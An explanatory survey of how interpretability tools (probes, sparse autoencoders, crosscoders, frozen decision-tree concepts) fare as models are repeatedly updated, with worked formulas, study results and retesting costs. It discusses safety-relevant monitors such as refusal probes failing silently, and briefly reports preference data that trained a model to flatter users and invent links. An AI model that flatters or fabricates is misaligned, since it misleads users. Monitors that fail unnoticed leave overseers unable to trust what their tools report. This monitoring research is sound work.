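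Reinforcement learning also gives mixed results. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that models trained only by reinforcement learning had barely changed from their base models, so these models could not be used to test whether a probe survives change. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded during training for writing code. An old probe's score on this model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a new probe fitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting the probe therefore recovered only about half of the loss, perhaps because the information had become harder to read or had partly disappeared.

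The topic of the fine-tuning may matter too. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning for privacy did the most damage to probes for private information, whereas fine-tuning for safety left a probe for refusals comparatively stable. A developer therefore can't tell whether a probe still works just from whether the update was about the same topic.

Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model often work on its chat version as well. Tsatsos describes a 2024 test by Kissane and colleagues, who replaced a chat model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. For Mistral-7B, an autoencoder trained on the base model preserved 98.85 per cent, compared with 99.01 per cent for one trained on the chat model itself. But for the smaller Gemma 2B, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed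 the chat model's activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues tested several other pairs of models in 2026 and found reconstructions 7 to 8 per cent worse. The old features remained relevant in the chat models but were active in different patterns.

If a feature responds to different passages after further training, its old label may be wrong even though the autoencoder still reconstructs the activations well.

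Researchers can also use an old autoencoder to look for what training changed. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of features. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) runs every checkpoint through one fixed autoencoder and calculates each feature's change as

change = average strength at the end − average strength at the start

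A positive number should mean that training amplified the feature. But a lower reading from a fixed autoencoder can mean either that the model uses the concept less or that the concept's direction has moved. If the direction turns by 30 degrees and the model uses the concept as much as before, the reading along the old direction falls by about 13 per cent. A fixed autoencoder also has no feature for an entirely new concept.

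Probes and autoencoders can still work after further training even if the model no longer uses the concepts they detect through the same mechanism. Tsatsos cites Prakash and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking objects and their properties, and Nguyen and colleagues, who found that some ways of training a model to refuse requests produced a distinct refusal mechanism. A probe that still detects harmful requests does not show whether training strengthened an existing mechanism or produced a distinct one.

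### How one update disturbs other knowledge

The six-weight network shows how training on one example can make the answer to another wrong. Its training step improved the answer for the inputs 5 and 2. Before the step, the network correctly returned 0 for the inputs 5 and 5. Afterward, unit A computes 1.075 × 5 − 0.97 × 5 = 0.525, and the output is 0.59 × 0.525, or about 0.31. The training example didn't involve equal numbers, but both calculations use unit A. The answer for 2 and 5 stays correct because it depends on unit B.

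Ren and colleagues study this effect in language models. Let u be the token a model is learning to predict and o some other prediction it already makes. For one small step of size η,

change in log P(o) ≈ η × [gradient of log P(o)] · [gradient of log P(u)]

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Learning u makes o more likely if the two gradients point in similar directions and less likely if they point in opposing directions. The second case is called interference, and it has many chances to occur in large models whose features share neurons.

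Ren and colleagues distinguish two patterns of forgetting. In a collision, a few updates conflict violently with what the model already predicts. They detect these updates with a quantity they call energy:

E = 1 − 2P(target) + Σ P(token)²

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Energy is high only when the model is both confident and wrong. If the model gives the training target a probability of 0.05, one wrong token 0.9 and another 0.05, then E = 1 − 0.1 + 0.815 = 1.715. If it instead spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens, E is only 0.99, even though the target has a 1 per cent chance.

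In erosion, many weak conflicts push in the same direction. For example, suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with A, B, C or D, and is then trained on school mathematics, which repeatedly rewards it for starting with phrases like "To solve this". Each training example has little effect on the multiple-choice questions, but together they shift probability away from the four letters. Accuracy can stay the same if the test compares only those letters, because the right one may still be more probable than the other three.

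Collisions and erosion responded differently to intervention. Ignoring updates with very high energy reduced collisions and lowered the mathematics score by at most 2.6 percentage points, but barely affected erosion. Using a different response format for the mathematics protected the multiple-choice behaviour, and the model still learned the mathematics. These experiments support the distinction, though the formula describes only a single small step, and Ren and colleagues approximate it further to make it feasible to compute.

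Erosion is the harder pattern to handle for someone maintaining explanations, because they can't tell from the topic of the new data alone which explanations to recheck. For example, training on mathematics can weaken a circuit for answering history questions, because both tasks involve starting a reply.

After many updates, a model may also become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Ren and colleagues trace part of this to the readout, the final matrix that scores each token. The error signal has to pass back through this matrix to reach the earlier layers. If w is the readout and g is the error signal at the output, the share that gets through is the average of

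|wᵀg|² / |g|²

They trained models on about 100 million tokens of medical research text. This quantity gradually fell for mathematics, programming and general questions, but not for the medical text. Later checkpoints also learned those three subjects more slowly. Putting the original readout back restored some of the lost ability to learn, and it helped more where the quantity had fallen further (correlation 0.83).

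Changes to the readout also affect the lenses. The logit lens uses the model's current readout, but a Jacobian lens saved from an earlier checkpoint would apply that checkpoint's slopes to a network they no longer match.

### Drift in animal brains

Brains also change how they encode things while behaviour stays roughly the same, which neuroscientists call representational drift. Ziv, Burns and colleagues (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, recorded thousands of neurons in mice exploring a familiar place over several weeks. Some of these neurons, called place cells, are active when the animal is in a particular spot. The sets of place cells active on any two days overlapped by only about 15 to 25 per cent. The cells in the overlap were active in the same spots on both days, which was enough to work out the animal's position accurately.

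*Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex* (Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues, 2017) reports something similar in another part of the brain. Mice that had already learned to navigate a virtual maze kept performing well for a month, even as different neurons came to carry the information about the maze.

The closest parallel to a probe becoming outdated as a model keeps learning is a study of smell in mice. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021) trained a linear classifier to identify smells from the activity of neurons. After 32 days, the same classifier performed little better than chance.

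If the rest of the brain read these signals in a fixed way, the mice should have had trouble too. One explanation is that downstream neurons adjust as the signals change. *Self-healing codes* (Rule and O'Leary, 2022) simulated this. The simulated downstream neurons strengthened connections from inputs that were active at the same time as they were, while keeping their own overall activity within a normal range. Because many inputs carried overlapping information, those that had not yet changed could keep a downstream neuron responding correctly while it adjusted to those that had. The downstream neurons followed gradual drift without being given the correct response, which shows that this mechanism could work but not that brains use it.

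A network's later layers also adapt as its earlier layers change, but they do so through backpropagation, which adjusts all the layers together to reduce the same error. Rule and O'Leary's readers adapted without an external error signal. Neither process updates a researcher's probe, so the probe can fail while the model still works well.

The comparison fails in other ways too. A network with fixed weights does not drift, while a brain's encoding can change during weeks of practising the same task, for reasons neuroscientists still debate. Neuroscientists also record only a small sample of neurons and can lose track of individual cells, so some apparent drift may be measurement error. An AI researcher with two saved checkpoints can run identical inputs through both and compare every activation. But developers usually update a language model to change its behaviour, so when a direction moves,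 they cannot assume that it is harmless drift.

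## What would keep a continuously updated model interpretable?

Updates can change how a model works without changing its answers, so anyone who relies on old explanations has to limit what updates can change or keep rechecking the explanations. "Still interpretable" is too vague to check, but four more specific conditions cover most of it:

1. Concepts keep their meaning. A label written before an update still predicts when its feature is active on new inputs, and what happens when someone turns the feature up or down.
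2. The developer can locate changes. Given the checkpoints from before and after an update, they can list what changed inside the model, and transferring only those changes to the old checkpoint reproduces most of the new behaviour.
3. The developer can inspect each update before applying it, or soon afterwards. They write down what the update should change, and the updated model mostly bears this out.
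4. Retesting is affordable. Between one update and the next, the developer can check enough old explanations to keep the share of wrong ones below an agreed limit.

### A fixed list of concepts

The most direct way to keep concepts from changing is to define them outside the part of the model that learns. *Tree of Concepts* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical records. The method first trains a small decision tree, which sorts each patient using at most four yes-or-no tests on measurements such as age or blood pressure. The tree therefore has at most 16 endpoints, called leaves. Each leaf corresponds to a rule, such as "over 65 with low blood pressure". These rules are the model's concepts, and they stay fixed because the tree never changes after it is trained.

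A neural network then learns to predict each patient's leaf, and a final stage predicts the outcome from the network's leaf scores:

loss = error in predicting the leaf + λ × error in predicting the outcome

When new data arrive, training updates the network and the final stage but not the tree. If a new treatment saves many patients in one leaf, the final stage can learn a lower risk for that leaf while the leaf's rule stays the same. To reduce forgetting, training also mixes in stored records from earlier data, a technique called replay.

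Cho and colleagues used three datasets: 300 heart patients, about 250,000 people in a diabetes survey, and 50,000 stays in intensive care. They trained on one age group after another, and for intensive care also on successive periods of admission. The comparison models were an ordinary decision tree, XGBoost (which combines many trees) and FT-Transformer (a transformer for tables), all with replay. Each cell below gives the score on earlier data, then on current data:

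| Task | Decision tree | XGBoost | FT-Transformer | Tree of Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.63, 0.73 | 0.78, 0.85 | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.80, 0.85 |
| Diabetes | 0.35, 0.48 | 0.55, 0.61 | 0.52, 0.59 | 0.59, 0.63 |
| Intensive care deaths, by year | 0.61, 0.71 | 0.76, 0.81 | 0.73, 0.80 | 0.78, 0.82 |
| Intensive care deaths, by age | 0.58, 0.69 | 0.74, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.77 | 0.76, 0.80 |

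The scores are AUCs, except for diabetes, which uses macro-F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. The lead over XGBoost on earlier data is only 0.02 to 0.04, about the size of the standard errors, though it appears in all four comparisons. So the fixed concepts don't seem to reduce accuracy here.

The heart data are a weak test. The training set had only 180 patients and each leaf needed at least 50, so the tree can't have had more than three concepts. The replay memory could hold 2,048 records, enough to keep all of those patients.

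Freezing the tree helped but did not prevent forgetting by itself. When Cho and colleagues rebuilt the tree for each new group of heart patients, the score on earlier groups fell from 0.80 to 0.73. With the tree frozen but no replay, the score for earlier years of intensive care fell from 0.78 to 0.57, well below XGBoost, which scored 0.72 without replay. Privacy rules may stop some hospitals from keeping the old records that replay needs.

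The network's top leaf matched the tree's in 81 to 91 per cent of cases. In the rest, the explanation includes a rule that the patient doesn't satisfy. A hospital could catch these cases automatically by running the tree on the same patient. Cho and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the explanations useful.

### What if the tree lacks a concept?

A leaf might contain 100 patients, 20 of whom have a new disease that no test in the tree detects. Half of those 20 die, compared with 10 per cent of the other 80, so the death rate for the whole leaf is 18 per cent. A model that predicts from the leaf alone must give every patient an 18 per cent risk of death, which is far too low for those with the new disease.

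If other measurements distinguish these patients, the network could make better predictions by giving them slightly different leaf scores. This would be leakage, like the concept scores that carried hidden information separating ravens from crows. An auditor would see the same rule as before, even though the model now relied on information that isn't in the rule.

Cho and colleagues leave updating the list of concepts to future work. They also assume that the input columns never change, so the model couldn't use a newly invented blood test. A cautious solution would be to add concepts without redefining old ones. For example, the hospital could split the leaf into one for patients with the new disease and one for patients without it. The old rule would still describe both groups together, so earlier explanations would remain true, though less detailed than new ones.

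Ferreira, Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Linear Continual Learning for Time Series based on VC-Theoretical Generalization Bounds*, describe SyMPLER, a forecasting model that grows by adding simple linear formulas, each for one region of the inputs. It compares its errors with those of a forecast that just repeats the latest value. If its average error stays higher for long enough, it fits a new formula to the data from that period and leaves the old ones unchanged. A person can read any of the formulas, and one for summer weather doesn't change when winter comes. But the collection gets longer as conditions vary, and a new formula can presumably take over inputs that an old one used to handle.

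Ordinary training doesn't prevent a feature's meaning from changing. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) tracks features during the training of a model that matches images with text and uses only a few features at a time. One feature changed from "goatee" to Ryan Gosling and then to David Beckham, and another changed from eye makeup to conjunctivitis. Sparsity may make features easier to label at a given checkpoint, but those labels can become wrong as training continues.

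### Comparing checkpoints with a crosscoder

Without a fixed list of concepts, a developer has to find out which ones an update has changed. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint is a poor way to do this, because two autoencoders can have different features even when the model is the same. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and others introduced in 2024, is a sparse autoencoder for two or more models or checkpoints at once. For each input, it produces a single list of feature strengths f, but every feature has a separate arrow for each checkpoint:

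x̂_old = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ_old, x̂_new = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ_new

If a feature's vectors have similar lengths in both checkpoints, both seem to use the feature. If its vector in the older checkpoint has length zero, the feature appears to be new.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that such features are often not new at all. The cause is the original sparsity penalty:

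λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ_old‖ + ‖dᵢ_new‖)

If the rest of the loss is squared error and f is fixed at 1, the loss is lowest when an arrow's length is the concept's strength minus λ/2. With λ at 0.2, a concept with strength 1 in the new checkpoint and 0.1 in the old one gets arrows of length 0.9 and 0, respectively. The concept therefore looks absent from the old checkpoint, though it is weakly present there. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

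The other error, latent decoupling, can occur even if the concept is equally strong in both checkpoints. A shared feature with two arrows of length 1 has a penalty of 2λ. Two separate features, each with an arrow of length 1 in a different checkpoint, have the same total penalty. A crosscoder can therefore make it look as if one concept disappeared and another arrived when nothing changed.

Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, with its chat version. The crosscoder produced 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most failed checks for these two errors. The errors almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the penalty with a limit on how many features could be active at once. Under this limit, splitting a shared concept into two features uses two of the available places instead of one. Some of the genuine chat features responded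 to false statements by the user or to different kinds of requests the model should refuse.

They also ran something close to the transfer test in the second condition. They took the base model's activations, replaced the part that the crosscoder could describe with its description of the chat model, and ran the rest of the chat model from there. This reduced the difference from the real chat model's predictions by 78 per cent for the first nine tokens they scored, and by 59 per cent over whole responses, compared with using the base activations unchanged. That is decent evidence that crosscoders find much of what changed. But over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder couldn't describe accounted for at least as much of the difference.

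A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept, which needs a new label, from an old concept that has become active in different situations and may only need its label retested.

Frequent updates may each change very little, and ordinary crosscoders often miss narrow changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a version that reserves some features for differences between the models. On ten test models with known changes from fine-tuning, it found a relevant feature every time, and steering with that feature confirmed its effect. An earlier method succeeded on six, and standard crosscoders with a limit on active features on four or five. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a crosscoder that also reserves features for each model and can compare models with different designs. This could help when a developer replaces a model instead of updating it. In a comparison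 of a Qwen model with a Llama model, it found a feature for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives only in Qwen, and one for American exceptionalism only in Llama.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to follow features through the pre-training of three language models with about a billion weights each. They estimated how much removing each feature would affect the model's choice of the right verb form, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect across checkpoints. In Pythia, at checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, a feature for nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions", had shares of 0, 0.18 and 0.82. A feature for the word fragment "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, so its effect nearly disappeared at the second checkpoint and had returned by the third.

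Someone who compared only the first and last of those checkpoints would have thought the "man" feature had been important throughout. A developer should therefore compare checkpoints after every update, but a separate crosscoder for each pair would have its own list of features. Following a feature through many updates requires one crosscoder for all the checkpoints, and the developer would have to retrain it after each update.

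### Does confining an update protect explanations?

A developer can restrict where changes happen instead of looking for them afterwards. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) lets the weights change but penalises changes to those that mattered most for earlier tasks.

A frozen weight can still come to play a different role in a network if training changes the components that feed into it. In the six-weight network, changing unit A's incoming weights changes what A passes on to the output, even if its outgoing weight stays the same. The same problem can affect any frozen component in a large network.

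Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, argue that weights are the wrong thing to protect because each one serves many unrelated concepts. They protect the features of a frozen sparse autoencoder instead, and measure a feature's drift as the average size of the change in its strength:

drift of feature i = average of |strength now − strength before|

In one version, the training penalty discourages drift in features the new task doesn't use and encourages some movement in those it does. Another version stores 200 text sequences from each earlier task and is meant to keep how strongly every feature responds to them unchanged.

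Ning and colleagues tested this on models with 8 and 9 billion weights that learned a series of tasks. With a weak EWC penalty, the models had lost about 10 per cent of each task's score by the end, and with a strong one they were much worse at learning new tasks. Protecting the weights important for one task also constrained other tasks' features 91 to 96 per cent as strongly as that task's own features. Protecting features instead reduced this to 43 to 61 per cent. The version with stored text kept earlier skills better than any other method in two of the three main comparisons.

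Penalizing feature drift comes closer to preserving explanations than protecting weights does. If a feature keeps the same strength on the same passages, a label based on those passages should still fit. But the main results are about skills, not the accuracy of labels. The penalty covers only the layers that have an autoencoder and the texts used to measure drift. Later layers can still learn to use an unchanged feature differently. The features that the new task uses can also change, so their labels are the first to recheck.

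### Inspecting the data before training

A developer can also examine an update's training data before using it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this with the pairs of answers used in preference training, to find out what else the preferred answers had in common, since a model may learn that too.

They ran the answers through a sparse autoencoder and grouped related features into concepts. They then grouped the pairs by topic, using the concepts that appeared in either answer. For each pair, a feature scores +1 if it is active in only the preferred answer, −1 if it is active in only the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. A concept's lead is the average of its features' scores, and the researchers calculate

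Δ = average lead within a topic − average lead in the rest of the data

If refusals have a lead of −0.3 in pairs about weapons and an average lead of 0.1 elsewhere, Δ is −0.4, so we would expect training to make the model less likely to refuse questions about weapons. Subtracting the average elsewhere matters because some features are more common in preferred answers on every topic, perhaps just because those answers are longer.

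Bhalla and colleagues made predictions of this kind for Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, an openly available preference dataset. The predictions explained 90 per cent of the variation in how much concepts changed after training (R² = 0.9). A second method, which predicted how the model would respond to particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. Many of these kinds made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data.

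The inspection also found that many of Dolci's preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, and separate safety benchmarks confirmed that training on them weakened the model's refusals. Other examples encouraged the model to flatter users about speculative physics, or to answer questions on sensitive subjects with links that were almost always invented.

These are impressive results for a method that can run before training starts. But the R² figures come from prompts in Dolci itself, and the same autoencoder supplied both the predictions and the measurements, so both would miss any concept it has no feature for. The method also predicts what a model will say more or less often, not which circuits will change. Preference pairs are also much easier to inspect than ordinary training text, which has no rejected version for comparison.

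Preventing the problems was harder than finding them. One approach, reward shaping, subtracts a concept's score s from the reward r that training tries to increase:

r′ = r − λs

Reversing the sign encourages a concept instead. In models with 7 to 70 billion weights, this fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without a matching increase in unnecessary refusals. Bhalla and colleagues also targeted four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, but only one, inventing links, showed a statistically significant drop.

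One of the failures involved questionable fan fiction, which training still made more common after the obvious examples were removed from the preference data. The researchers found many more examples in the data for an earlier stage of training, and suspect that related examples in the preference data had amplified what the model had already learned. If so, even a perfect inspection of one update's data would not always be enough to predict its effects, because these also depend on all the earlier training.

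### What would retesting cost?

Some feature labels will become wrong whatever the developer does. Suppose a model starts with 10,000 correct labels, and each update makes 2 per cent of the remaining correct ones wrong. The first update makes 200 labels wrong. If nobody corrects any, the share still correct after n updates is 0.98ⁿ. About half the labels are wrong after 34 updates, which is about eight months if the model is updated weekly.

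Writing 200 new labels is manageable for a language model, but somebody first has to find the 200 that have become wrong. If scoring a label takes 200 passages, as it did for Paulo and Belrose, checking all 10,000 takes two million judgements. The developer could instead check a tenth of the labels after each update, in rotation, or use a tool such as a crosscoder to choose which to check. The table assumes that the tool flags 90 per cent of the labels that have just become wrong and 5 per cent of all the others, and that checking a label always reveals whether it is wrong.

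| What the developer checks | Labels per update | Passages per update | Labels wrong after 34 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| A tenth, in rotation | 1,000 | 200,000 | 9% |
| Labels that the tool flags | About 670 | About 134,000 | 3% |
| Everything | 10,000 | 2 million | 0% |

With a tool this good, the developer would do less work than with rotation and have fewer wrong labels. Real tools may be much worse, and the 2 per cent rate is also a guess. The developer could estimate the real rate by rechecking 400 randomly chosen labels that were correct before the update. If the true rate is 2 per cent, about eight will now be wrong, and the estimate will usually fall between 0.6 and 3.4 per cent. That is rough, but it would show if an update had spoiled a fifth of the labels.

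Explanations of circuits take far more work to redo. Gao and colleagues needed about a day for each circuit they interpreted by hand. At that rate, a company that released a new version every day would need about 200 full-time analysts to keep 200 circuits explained.

An old autoencoder can still reconstruct the model's activations while its individual features become less useful. Checking only reconstruction, and training the autoencoder further if it fails, would take much less work but could miss this problem. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, trained two language models for five rounds, each time on text that the previous version had written. For comparison, they trained copies on the same amount of real text. Over the rounds, the original autoencoders generally did worse on the models trained on their own text than on the copies.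 Training the autoencoders further mostly closed this gap.

In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the features did not recover as well. Probes that could use all the features did about as well as in the comparison model, but probes limited to the best one, two or five features still did worse. The information was still present but spread over more features, so a label for any one of them revealed less. Results for the larger model, Gemma-2-2B, were mixed.

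Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen using a simplified, linear autoencoder. Suppose activations have a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 in the direction perpendicular to it, and the autoencoder keeps only the first. Its error is 1. If an update turns both directions by 30 degrees, the old autoencoder captures

4 cos² 30° + sin² 30° = 3.25

of the total variance of 5, so its error rises to 1.75. Further training can find the new direction and bring the error back to 1. But when an autoencoder keeps several directions, further training may describe the same space with a different set of features, like the two sets of arrows for the clock face, and the old labels then no longer fit. Developers should therefore retest the labels themselves, preferably with interventions as well as passages.

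### How much should a developer freeze?

Freezing a model's concepts makes its explanations easier to maintain, but a model that can't learn new concepts will eventually fail or mix them into its old ones, where they are hard to see. Whether freezing is worth that risk depends on the model. A hospital model with 16 rules can reasonably stay frozen between scheduled reviews, when doctors could split a rule or add one. Freezing makes the most sense for models trained on tables and time series, which are also the only models discussed here that keep their concepts' definitions fixed by design.

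Nobody can list all of a language model's concepts in advance, but its developer could choose a few that matter most for safety, such as harmful requests, and discourage those from changing while letting the rest of the model change freely. The tools for this have only partly worked so far. Minder and colleagues located many of the changes in a model with two billion weights, and Bhalla and colleagues predicted the effects of one round of preference training in a model with eight billion. Neither study followed a model through a long series of updates.

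Protecting a concept also doesn't guarantee that the model will keep using it. After enough updates, a model might refuse harmful requests because of a newly learned feature, even though the protected feature still responds to all the right passages. The developer could check for this by removing the protected feature after each update and seeing whether refusals still fall as much as before.
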